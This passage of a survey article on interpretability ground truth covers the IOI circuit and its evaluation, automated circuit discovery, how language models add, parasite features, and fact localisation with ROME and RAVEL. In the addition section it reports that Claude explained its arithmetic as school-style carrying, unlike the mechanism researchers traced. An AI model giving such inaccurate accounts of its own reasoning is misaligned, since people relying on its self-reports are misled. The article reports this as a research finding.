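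These results are strong for such a small circuit, but the circuit doesn't fully explain agreement in the model. Yao and colleagues chose some of the neurons by hand and know of another head that carries some of the same information. The circuit also fails on some sentences with an added adverb. The contrast with Timkey and Linzen's weak results suggests that an attention pattern resembling a parse tree is a poor guide to which components matter, though the two studies used different models and tests.

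Yao and colleagues also followed Pythia-1B through training. After 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, it already got 99% of the test pairs right, and two heads in the last layer carried most of the information about number. By step 18,000, a head two layers earlier had become the most important, and it stayed the most important until the end. In ten training runs of a smaller model, the three most important heads at step 2,000 were never the same three as at the end, though the models chose the correct verbs about as reliably at both points.

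## Known algorithms: indirect-object identification and addition

A parse tree shows how the words in a sentence are related, but not how to produce an answer. For some tasks, people know a procedure that always works, which is about as much ground truth about the task as one could want. Researchers have closely studied two such tasks: choosing the right name to finish a sentence, and adding small numbers.

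The sentence about names is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Researchers call the task indirect-object identification (IOI), because the right continuation, "Mary", is the indirect object of "gave". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, give an algorithm for it:

1. Find all the names (Mary, John, John).
2. Drop any name that appears more than once (John).
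3. Output the remaining name (Mary).

They also describe the task with a second rule, which is to choose the name that isn't the subject of the last clause. John is the subject of "gave", so this rule also gives "Mary". The two rules agree on every sentence in the team's main dataset, which fills 15 templates with random names, places and objects. So before anyone looked inside a model, people knew the right answer and at least two ways to get it, but not whether GPT-2 small, the model in the study, used either.

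### Tracing the answer back from the output

A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before it converts scores into probabilities. Wang and colleagues measured performance by the logit difference, the score for the right name ("Mary") minus the score for the wrong one ("John"). The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, so the right name was typically about $e^{3.56} \approx 35$ times as probable as the wrong one. GPT-2 small gave the right name the higher score 99.3% of the time.

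The team introduced a technique called path patching to find the attention heads behind this preference. They ran the model on a normal sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Peter gave a drink to", which has no obvious answer. They then picked one head and one destination, such as the model's output, and replaced the head's direct contribution to that destination with its contribution on the three-name sentence. They left the head's effects through other heads unchanged. If the logit difference fell sharply, the route carried information that mattered for the answer.

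The researchers worked backwards from the output. By patching the direct routes to it, they found three heads in the later layers that push it strongly towards the right name. These heads, which they called name movers, attend mostly to "Mary" and copy whatever name they attend to. When the researchers simulated one of these heads attending to a single name, that name was among the head's five most promoted tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head.

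To find out why the name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John", the team patched the routes that affect where they attend. This led to four more heads, which attend to the second "John" and steer the name movers away from both Johns. These four heads mostly pass on the position of the first "John" rather than the name itself. Earlier in the circuit, the team found heads that detect that "John" is repeated. Changing the position information in these earlier heads' output lowered the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the four steering heads directly. Changing the name but keeping its position had less than 8% of that effect.

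The full circuit has 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven classes:

| Class | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and pass on its position |
| Induction heads | 4 | At the second "John", attend to the word after the first, which also reveals the repetition |
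| S-inhibition heads | 4 | At the last word, steer the name movers away from "John" (S stands for subject) |
| Name movers | 3 | At the last word, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Take over when the name movers are switched off |

The first five classes fit the three-step algorithm fairly well, but nobody could have predicted the last two from it. Wang and colleagues speculate that the negative name movers make the model's predictions less confident, which lowers its training loss when it is wrong. They discovered the backup heads when they switched off all three name movers and, to their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

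### The tests the circuit passed and failed

Wang and colleagues set three criteria for a good circuit. $F(C)$ is the average logit difference when only the circuit $C$ runs normally and every other head is fixed at its average over three-name sentences. $F(M)$ is the average logit difference for the whole model.

Faithfulness requires the circuit's logit difference to be close to the full model's. The circuit's was 3.10 and the model's was 3.56, so the circuit recovered 87% of the model's performance.

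Completeness requires the circuit and the model to stay close when the researchers remove the same heads $K$ from both:

$$\text{incompleteness}(K) = \big|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\big|$$

This detects a problem that faithfulness misses. Suppose a model has two separate groups of heads, either of which can do the task alone. A circuit containing only one group would be perfectly faithful. But if we remove that group from both the circuit and the model, the circuit fails, while the model can still do the task using the other group.

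A circuit of 26 heads has more than 67 million subsets, so the team could test only some of them. When they removed random sets of heads or a whole class at a time, the incompleteness scores were small. They then built sets one head at a time, always choosing the head that made the score worse. These sets scored as high as 3.09, or 87% of the model's logit difference. They mixed heads from several classes and usually had no obvious interpretation, and the team left them for future work.

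Minimality requires that every head $v$ in the circuit makes a difference once some other set $K$ is gone:

$$\text{minimality}(v, K) = \big|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)\big|$$

Every head passed, but the bar was low. For some heads, the effect was only about 1% of the model's logit difference.

The team also compared the circuit with a simpler one without the negative and backup name movers. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, so it was more faithful than the published circuit. It did much worse when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads, which is a good reason to prefer the larger circuit. But when they searched head by head, they found similarly large failures in both.

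The circuit contains only attention heads because the team did not intervene on the model's other main components, the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each token position separately. Removing any single MLP after the first layer did little harm, but removing all of them together made the model unable to do the task. The team acknowledges these gaps and describes its circuit as an explanation that fails the hardest tests.

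### From a finding to an answer key

Finding a circuit by hand takes a great deal of work. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the most laborious part with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts with every connection in the network, works backwards from the output and tries to remove each connection $e$ by replacing what it carries with activations from an altered input. It deletes the connection for good if

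$$D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H \setminus e) - D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

$G$ is the full model, $H$ is what remains of the circuit so far, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the circuit's predictions are from the model's. The researcher chooses the threshold $\tau$, and a higher threshold usually leaves a smaller circuit.

To test ACDC, Conmy and colleagues compared the circuits it found with published ones, including the IOI circuit. On another task, in which GPT-2 small has to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

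Conmy and colleagues scored ACDC and two other methods by how many of the published connections each one found and how many others it wrongly included. In their version, the IOI circuit has 1,041 connections. A method that returned 1,000 connections, 800 of them in the published circuit, would have found 77% of the published connections and wrongly included 200 of the roughly 31,000 others, or 0.6%. The reliability of these figures depends on the accuracy of the published circuit, which is why they put "ground-truth" in quotation marks. They warn that researchers had probably included some unnecessary connections and missed more important ones.

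Some later papers use the term with less caution. O'Neill and Bui (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, refer to "ground-truth circuits" without quotation marks, though they acknowledge in their limitations that circuits found by hand may be incomplete. *IBCircuit* (2026) tests whether its method can reproduce circuits from earlier work, including IOI. *S^3martCirc* (2026) calls the IOI circuit a "reliable reference" and treats agreement with it as a reason to trust the method on tasks without one. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) treats the circuit as more open to revision. It keeps the original heads and searches for others to add, as part of a study of whether circuits explain a model's errors.

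The IOI circuit is a weak standard for these methods because it isn't independent of them. Wang and colleagues found it by patching, and ACDC automates the patching step of the same workflow. The papers also share an author, Arthur Conmy, who was first author on the ACDC paper. The comparison is still useful because it shows that a program can reproduce what experts did by hand. But if patching systematically misses part of a mechanism, the experts and the program will both miss it, and the program will still get a high score.

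O'Neill and Bui's method finds heads without patching, so it provides a more independent check on the published circuit. They train a sparse autoencoder on the outputs of attention heads for five normal sentences and five altered to have no right answer. They then select heads whose strongest features include many that appear only for the normal sentences. However, they used the published circuit to choose the cutoff for how many heads to include.

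Their results also show how a reference circuit can penalise a better answer:

| | Heads | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 144 | 3.55 |
| Published circuit | 26 | 4.11 |
| O'Neill and Bui's circuit | 40 | 3.62 |

O'Neill and Bui describe their circuit as slightly worse than the published one because its logit difference is lower. But if the aim is to explain GPT-2 small, their circuit is closer, because its logit difference is within 0.07 of the model's, compared with 0.56 for the published circuit. A method scored against the published circuit would still score lower for including the extra heads. In the original paper, the published circuit's logit difference was only 3.10. O'Neill and Bui may have measured a different value largely because they replaced the other heads' activations with those from altered sentences instead of averages.

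A method can even do well without finding any of the published heads. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran six methods on the IOI task. Three of them show the range:

| Method | Score when other parts get altered activations | Score when other parts are set to zero | Share of published heads found |
|---|---|---|---|
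| EAP-IG, which estimates the effects of patching from gradients | 1.00 | 0.70 | 60% |
| ACDC | 0.21 | 0.04 | 13% |
| CD-T, which tracks relevant signals through the network | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0% |

A score of 1 means the circuit fully recovers the model's behaviour. Seth and colleagues attribute ACDC's low scores to their test, which forced every method to return a circuit of a fixed size. CD-T's circuit did very well, but 12 of its 15 top-ranked components were MLPs and the other three were heads outside the published circuit. Because Wang and colleagues did not look for individual MLPs, a method gets no credit for finding them. We can't tell from the published circuit whether the model normally relies on CD-T's components. It is also unclear whether the model normally relies on the two nearly separate circuits that Chen and colleagues found.

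Unlike a chess position, the published circuit varies in size from paper to paper. Wang and colleagues list 26 heads, while Seth and colleagues use 15 "canonical" ones. Haklay and colleagues, who tested an AI agent on published circuits, use 18, leaving out the eight backup name movers.

### Sentences that repeat both names

Researchers can also test a proposed circuit by predicting where the model will fail. Wang and colleagues reasoned that GPT-2 small should make more mistakes if both names appeared twice, so they added a second mention of Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", before John hands anything over. The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% for normal sentences. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone wasn't the cause. This supports the claim that the model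 relies on detecting repetition, although the researchers acknowledge that someone could have thought of such sentences without knowing the circuit.

If "Mary was happy" comes between the trip to the store and John's gift, each name appears twice, so the three-step algorithm drops both and has nothing left to output. The other rule, choosing the name that isn't the subject of the last clause, still gives "Mary". In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) ran the published circuit on sentences of this kind and on sentences with three Marys.

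| Sentence | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One "Mary" | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The model's preference for "Mary" weakened but didn't disappear, so neither rule describes its behaviour. The circuit's preference stayed strong, even though the algorithm it supposedly carries out can't answer these questions.

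Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way researchers test circuits. Researchers fix everything outside the circuit at its average, including most of the routes from the input to the heads that detect repetition. The published circuit keeps the route from the second "John" but not the one from the second "Mary". It can therefore detect only that "John" is repeated, so it always steers away from "John", the wrong answer. One S-inhibition head attends mainly to the second "John" in the circuit, although in the full model it divides its attention about equally between the second "John" and the second "Mary". The researchers' choice of routes had in effect built the answer into the circuit. Nobody could have noticed this with the original sentences, because "John" is the only name they repeat.

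The team then searched for the circuits that the model uses on the new sentences and found the same 26 heads, with ten extra connections for each additional "Mary". These circuits recovered roughly three quarters of the model's performance. This is strong evidence for the heads that Wang and colleagues identified, which seem to matter beyond the original templates. The three-step description holds up less well because it doesn't explain how the model decides which repeated name to suppress. The model does better when "Mary" comes before "John", and one of the previous token heads favours whichever name comes first.

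Other changes to the sentences produce less agreement. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) created seven versions of the IOI task, for example by adding a third person or replacing the names with single letters. They extracted a circuit from each version with an automated method, then tested whether it worked on related versions. They tested 21 pairs of versions across three models. Each circuit worked on the other version's sentences in three pairs, only one did in 14 pairs, and neither did in four. In GPT-2 small, none of the seven pairs worked in both directions.

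This result doesn't contradict Nainani and colleagues, who started with the published heads and looked for what they needed to add, whereas Rai and colleagues extracted a new circuit each time and kept only the top 5% of connections. But this result makes "the IOI circuit" harder to use as an answer key, because the correct circuit may depend on the sentence's wording.

Most circuit-finding methods assume that a single circuit covers a whole set of inputs, though Bayat Makou and colleagues note that researchers increasingly question this. Rai and colleagues showed how the assumption can mislead by deliberately mixing two tasks, addition and recalling which object was in which box. They used Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, and a scale on which 1 would match the full model. The addition circuit scored −0.17 on the box task, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition. A single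 circuit extracted from the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. These scores were at least as high as those of the separate circuits on their own tasks, so someone who saw only the mixed circuit's scores could mistake two mechanisms for one.

### When the agent has read the paper

Now that AI agents can carry out interpretability research, published circuits can be used to score their work. Haklay and colleagues scored an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 against six of these circuits. The agent could look at attention patterns, patch activations and write new sentences to test its ideas. It made 6,382 tool calls, an average of about 14 for each analysis of a component. A second model, GPT-5, judged whether the agent's explanations matched the published ones.

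The agent did fairly well, but overall no better than a simpler system in which Claude explained a fixed set of experimental results in one attempt. Because the evaluation compared the agent's explanations with published ones, the agent got no credit for designing sensible follow-up experiments.

A more basic problem is that the IOI paper was apparently in Claude's training data. When the researchers asked Claude about the circuit without giving it any experimental results, it listed all three name movers and all four S-inhibition heads by layer and number, though it made a couple of mistakes, such as also listing a previous token head as a duplicate token head. GPT-5, the judge, showed signs of prior exposure to the circuit too. Claude never mentioned recognising the task while analysing the heads, and most of its explanations used different terms from the paper's, so the researchers could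 easily have missed the problem.

They tried to measure how much the agent relied on memory by corrupting its experimental results. They mixed each true result with a shuffled one:

$$\text{result shown} = (1 - \alpha) \times \text{true result} + \alpha \times \text{shuffled result}$$

Claude's score fell substantially once $\alpha$ passed 0.7, so it did use the evidence. If it were simply reciting the paper, its score should hardly change even at $\alpha = 1$, where the results are meaningless. With less noise its score barely changed, which could mean that it fell back on memory or that it could still detect the pattern.

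Claude didn't recall the published circuit for a task about which object is in which box, but it could guess a similar algorithm from the task alone. Simple tasks often have a sensible algorithm that is easy to guess, so an agent can produce a plausible explanation without learning anything about the model. Board games are less vulnerable to these shortcuts because researchers can generate a position that has never appeared in any text. They can also write new IOI sentences, but the agent would still be checked against the same published circuit.

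Haklay and colleagues therefore propose a test that needs no published explanation. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. The size of the change is the distance between the two heads, and a good grouping should put nearby heads together. They scored each grouping from −1 to 1, where higher means heads are closer to their own group than to others. For IOI, random groups scored −0.28, the published groups 0.21 and the agent's groups 0.03 on average.

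This supports the groups that Wang and colleagues identified, without using expert judgement to score them. The published groups for two other tasks look less authoritative. They scored only 0.02 on a task about the colours of objects, and on one about acronyms they scored 0.16, compared with 0.30 for the agent's best grouping. However, the test can't show whether a group's description is correct, because swapping the labels "name movers" and "duplicate token heads" wouldn't change the score.

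### Addition without carrying

The answer to an addition problem and the textbook method for finding it are undisputed. But small networks that learned modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock face, used geometry instead of carrying, and researchers have found other surprising methods in full language models.

Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. They found that each model represents a number $a$ approximately as

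$$\text{helix}(a) = C\,\Big[\,a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\ \text{ for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100\,\Big]$$

where $C$ is a matrix fitted to the model's activations. The first term increases steadily with the number. Each cosine and sine pair places the number on a circle that repeats every $T$ steps, so numbers with the same last digit share a point on the circle with $T = 10$.

A model could add numbers on this circle by adding their angles. In 36 + 59, the 6 is at 216 degrees and the 9 is at 324 degrees, which add up to 540 degrees, or one and a half turns. The half turn corresponds to 5, the last digit of 95. The circle with $T = 100$ and the steadily increasing term can provide the rest of the answer.

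Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by inserting fitted values into the models' activations, which preserved much of the models' ability to add. They could also describe important components in terms of the helices for the two inputs and their sum. However, they did not isolate the step in which the models combine the two angles, so their evidence is stronger for how the models represent numbers than for how they add them.

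Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues appeared to reach a different conclusion in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024). They found many individual neurons that respond to simple patterns, such as a number within a certain range or an answer with a certain remainder, and that raise the scores of matching answers. For 36 + 59, one neuron might favour answers between 90 and 100 while another favours answers ending in 5. Together they favour 95. When the researchers switched off the neurons whose patterns fitted a problem, accuracy fell more than when they switched off the same number of other important neurons. They called the mechanism a "bag of heuristics" and argued that the models have no single algorithm for arithmetic.

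Both studies included GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so a difference in models can't fully explain the disagreement. The studies may partly be describing the same thing in different ways. A neuron that favours answers ending in 5 responds to every tenth number, and a wave that repeats every ten steps can describe that response well. A model could use a collection of such neurons to do something close to adding angles. If so, the accounts are compatible, just as Clock and Pizza may be two versions of one method. The accounts would conflict if the neurons' contributions didn't combine as the trigonometry requires, but nobody has isolated that step, so it's still unclear whether they do.

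In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025), Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They built a substitute for the model in which interpretable features replace the MLPs, then followed how the features influence each other. One route estimated the rough size of the answer. Another found the last digit as if from a memorised table, where a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together the routes gave 95.

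This account overlaps with both of the others, since its table entry resembles a heuristic and its split between rough size and last digit resembles the helix's steadily increasing term and repeating circles. None of the three accounts has the model adding the digits from right to left and carrying.

When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. This correctly describes the school method, which Claude could have learned from the many explanations in its training text, but it does not match what the researchers traced. Nobody has an independent record of the calculation to decide between the two. The trace has better support because it comes from activations during the calculation, while Claude gave its explanation afterwards. The trace could still be wrong in places, since the substitute model only approximates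 the original. The Anthropic team reported that its method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried.

Even within addition, one circuit may not be enough. Rai and colleagues tested five pairs of addition variants in Llama-3.1-8B. In three pairs, each variant's circuit worked on the other variant, and in the remaining two, only one variant's circuit did. When they used a program to group sums by which connections mattered, a circuit for sums of three numbers also worked for sums of two, but not the reverse.

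### A carry that passes the swap test

Knowing the textbook method can also mislead researchers, because it gives them something plausible to look for. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested a suggestion from an interpretability benchmark that a model might store a "carry the one" variable. They did this by swapping activations in Llama-3.1-8B, as in the XOR experiments.

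For example, 27 + 64 = 91 requires a carry and 18 + 11 = 29 does not. If a direction in the model's activations represents the carry, inserting its value from 18 + 11 while the model adds 27 and 64 should produce 81. The usual method, which looks for such a direction by rotating the space of activations, did not work reliably. When Sutter and colleagues also allowed the search to stretch and skew two of the rotated dimensions, the swaps worked far more often, which would normally count as good evidence that the model carries.

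They argue that it is an illusion, which a simplified version with two numbers makes clear. Suppose $u$ is 1 when a sum needs a carry and −1 when it doesn't, but the model never uses $u$ to add. Suppose also that $v$ is 0 for ordinary sums, but that pushing it up or down adds ten to the answer or subtracts ten from it. A search method is free to describe these two numbers with two others:

$$p = u, \qquad q = v - u, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad v = q + p$$

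For 27 + 64, $u = 1$ and $v = 0$, so $p = 1$ and $q = -1$. The researcher replaces $p$ with its value from 18 + 11, which is $-1$, and leaves $q$ unchanged. Then $v = -1 + (-1) = -2$, and the answer drops from 91 to 81. Swapping $p$ between two sums that both need a carry doesn't change the answer. The variable $p$ passes every test for a carry, even though $u$ has no effect on $v$ in the model and the search method created the link between them.

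Sutter and colleagues call such a variable a parasite feature. To show how easily one can arise, they looked for a rule that no competent English speaker would follow, that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. They found a variable in Pythia-1B that seemed to implement this rule, although the model doesn't follow it in normal use.

To test whether Llama-3.1-8B uses the supposed carry, Sutter and colleagues removed the two dimensions that contain it. Accuracy on two-digit addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at 99.1%. If the model depended on this variable to carry, removing it should have made many answers wrong by ten. They also used the same distinction between sums with and without a carry to change answers by amounts other than ten, changes unrelated to carrying.

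The removal test isn't conclusive, because models can compensate for missing parts, as GPT-2 small did when Wang and colleagues switched off its name movers. Llama-3.1-8B might also represent a carry somewhere else. But the researchers knew the task perfectly, had a correct algorithm and an intervention that gave the predicted answers, and still identified a variable that the model apparently doesn't need.

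## Recorded facts: factual recall and real-world quantities

Gazi University has its headquarters in Ankara, Turkey, but no procedure can derive that from the university's name. A model that correctly completes "The headquarters of Gazi University is in" must have learned the answer from text or guessed it from related facts. Because there is no textbook method to look for, as there was with addition, researchers look for the place where the model stores the answer, or for a direction in its activations that matches a recorded value such as a latitude or a date.

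### One record in CounterFact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 records that pair a fact with a false alternative. The subjects, relations and answers come from Wikidata, a public database that volunteers maintain. The record for Gazi University contains:

| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| Subject | Gazi University |
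| Relation | Location of headquarters |
| True answer | Ankara |
| False alternative | Glasgow |
| Rewordings | Two, such as "Gazi University is headquartered in" |
| Neighbours | Ten sentences about other organisations based in Ankara, such as the Turkish Red Crescent |
| Indirect openings | Several, such as "Gazi University's headquarters is surrounded by" |

This is good external ground truth about the task. Wikidata's editors did not consult the model, and nobody disputes where the university is. A few records are less clear. In one, Frank Jakobsen plays "pastoral", a kind of music, but the test sentences don't make that obvious, and models wrote about landscapes and grazing instead. The scope is also narrow, since every record pairs a short English prompt with a short answer.

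The false alternative is there so that researchers can try to make a model treat it as true. If they can replace Ankara with Glasgow without changing anything else, they may have found where the model stores the fact.

### Causal tracing and the ROME edit

Meng and colleagues first looked for the activations that matter when GPT-2 XL recalls a fact. Their method, causal tracing, takes three runs of the model:

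1. Run the model normally on "The headquarters of Gazi University is in" and save every activation.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the vectors for "Gazi University", so that the model can no longer tell which organisation the sentence is about.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one saved activation, at one token and one layer, and let the rest of the computation continue.

The effect of that activation is the difference it makes to the right answer:

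$$\text{effect} = P(\text{Ankara} \mid \text{noise, one activation restored}) - P(\text{Ankara} \mid \text{noise})$$

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring activations just before the answer helped a lot, as expected. More surprisingly, restoring them in the middle layers at the last token of the subject also helped a lot. Restoring a single activation there, at layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 percentage points, nearly half of the loss.

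The MLPs seemed to be responsible. Restoring their outputs at the subject's last token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. However, restoring one MLP at a time had almost no effect, so the researchers restored ten neighbouring layers at once, which makes it harder to tell where the information is. The last token also wasn't always the important one. In "Mitsubishi Electric", only the first word mattered.

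Meng and colleagues then proposed that the middle MLPs store facts, and tested this by rewriting some. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats one matrix $W$ in an MLP as a memory. A key $k$ is a vector that identifies a subject, and $Wk$ is the value the memory returns for it. To move Gazi University to Glasgow, the researcher:

1. runs the model on short texts that end in "Gazi University" and averages the activations that enter the matrix, which gives the key $k_*$;
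2. searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the model predict "Glasgow", with a penalty for changing how it completes "Gazi University is a";
3. changes $W$ so that $k_*$ returns $v_*$ and other keys return nearly what they did before.

The last step has an exact solution:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

The matrix $C$ records which directions keys usually take in Wikipedia text, and its inverse turns the change away from those directions. Without that correction, and with keys of length 1, any other subject's value would shift in proportion to the dot product of its key with $k_*$. If the Turkish Red Crescent's key had a dot product of 0.1 with Gazi University's, its value would move a tenth as far towards Glasgow as Gazi University's would.

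On 7,500 CounterFact records, ROME did much better than ordinary further training of one layer:

| GPT-2 XL | Prefers the false answer | Prefers it when reworded | Still prefers the true answer for neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Further training | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Further training to make the model say that Gazi University is in Glasgow would often have made it say the same of the Turkish Red Crescent. ROME left the model's answers about similar organisations nearly unchanged, but its edits work in only one direction. After the edit, the model may still not mention Gazi University when someone asks for organisations based in Glasgow, because that takes a separate edit.

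The researchers also tried the edit at every layer. On average, edits at layer 18 carried over best to rewordings, and that layer was within the range they had identified by causal tracing. They took this agreement as evidence that they understood where and how the model stores facts.

### Whether the traced layer is the best one to edit

Two averages can agree even when the measurements for individual facts do not. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked for this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, completes correctly. For each fact, they measured how strongly causal tracing pointed to a layer, then edited the fact at that layer and measured how well the edit worked.

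Both measures run from 0 to 1. Suppose that GPT-J gives "Ankara" a probability of 0.80 normally, 0.05 with noise, and 0.35 with noise and one layer's information restored. Suppose also that an edit at that layer raises "Glasgow" from 0.01 to 0.95. Then

$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{0.35 - 0.05}{0.80 - 0.05} = 0.40 \qquad \text{rewrite score} = \frac{0.95 - 0.01}{1 - 0.01} = 0.95$$

If the traced layer is the right one to edit, facts with a higher tracing effect at a layer should have higher rewrite scores there. At layer 6, the usual place for ROME edits in GPT-J, the correlation was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues also tried to predict rewrite scores from the choice of layer and the tracing effect:

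| Information used | Share of variation in rewrite score explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Layer edited | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Once the layer is known, tracing adds 0.1 percentage points. Many facts appeared to be outside the layers people usually edit, but ROME could still rewrite them.

These figures slightly overstate the case against causal tracing. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation among the other layers for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues repeated the test with four editing methods and five kinds of edit, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. The choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left plenty for tracing to explain, yet tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. The largest gains came when they added noise to the subject and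 trained the model to give the right answer anyway, an edit that closely copies causal tracing and has no obvious practical use.

They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and only some happen to. Each layer adds to what earlier layers have passed on, so an edit in one place can override information from another. On this view, causal tracing may correctly identify where the information normally is, while editing shows where someone can change it. They still credit tracing with showing that the last token of the subject matters.

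CounterFact doesn't record which layer of a model stores a fact, and no outside source could supply that information. A CounterFact record gives the correct answer, such as Ankara, and researchers can use it to test whether an edit makes the model answer Glasgow instead, even when the prompt is reworded, without changing its answers about similar subjects. A successful edit is evidence that researchers can control the model's answer, but much weaker evidence that they have found where the original answer was stored.

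Later work makes a single location look less likely. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris to layer 16 for the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 for a third wording. This is only one fact, but if its location depends on the phrasing, it is hard to say which layer an edit should target. *Balancing Knowledge Updates* (2025) traced facts in Qwen2.5-7B and found that attention in the first five layers plays a large role, not only MLPs.

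*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reproduced some of the 2022 findings. It compared ordinary language models with models that fill in masked words in any order. In all four models, tracing pointed to the MLPs at the subject's last token in the early to middle layers, though recall was more spread out in the masked models.

Tracing a fact to a single place in a model is possible in principle if engineers build the model to allow it. *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026) describes a model with a separate memory divided into units called experts. Recall of a fact fell to 17% on average when the researchers suppressed its main expert, but stayed at 100% when they suppressed a different one. Ordinary language models don't have a separate memory of this kind.

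A wrong answer doesn't prove that the fact is missing, either. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) distinguishes facts a model hasn't stored from facts it has stored but can't retrieve when asked directly. Reasoning before answering can help the model recall the second kind. Even "the model doesn't know that Gazi University is in Ankara" is therefore a claim about the model's mechanism, and one wrong answer can't establish it.

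### Moving Paris to Japan

Researchers can also use recorded facts to test whether a method has isolated a feature. Paris, for example, has a country, a language, a continent and a time zone. If a method has isolated the feature for a city's country, changing that feature should make the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that applies this test to five kinds of entity: cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations.

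The test is a swap like the one for a carry in addition, here copying the supposed country feature from "Tokyo is a large city" into a sentence about Paris. Two scores measure the result:

- Cause is the share of swaps that change the target attribute as intended, such as the country from France to Japan.
- Isolation is the share of tests in which the other attributes stay correct, such as the language remaining French.

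The final score is the average of the two rates. If a swap changes the country 80% of the time and leaves the other attributes unchanged 60% of the time, the score is 70%.

Huang and colleagues tested eight methods on Llama 2-7B. These five show the range:

| Method | How it chooses the feature | New entities | New wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the whole activation | No choice | 40.5% | 39.5% |
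| SAE | A classifier picks SAE features that predict the attribute | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Adversarial probe | A probe finds directions that predict the attribute | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | Training on swaps that should change the attribute | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Multi-task DAS | The same, plus training to leave other attributes alone | 60.1% | 65.6% |

Averaged across Cause and Isolation, the SAEs scored no better than leaving the model unchanged. An unchanged model would score near zero on Cause and near 100% on Isolation, because the benchmark uses facts that the model already gets right. Its average would be about 50%.

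Some attributes were hard to separate with any method, and the same pairs were hard for all five methods that learned from labelled examples. Country and language tended to change together, as did latitude and longitude, while language and continent were easier to separate. In one test, a swap that should have changed only a city's continent also changed its time zone 62% of the time.

This could be caused by a flaw in the methods or by how the model works. The true values come from sources such as the official list of Nobel Prizes and are mostly beyond dispute. But no outside source shows that a model ought to store a city's country separately from its language. A model told that Paris is in Japan might sensibly infer that people there speak Japanese, and would score lower for doing so. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows in advance how far the attributes can be separated,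 so a perfect score may be impossible.

The benchmark's questions also differ in how definite their correct answers are. The researchers accepted latitudes within two degrees of the recorded value, and they judged by hand whether the model's definitions of verbs were sensible. They had no correct answer to look up for whether people associate an occupation with men or women, so they checked only that the model was consistent.

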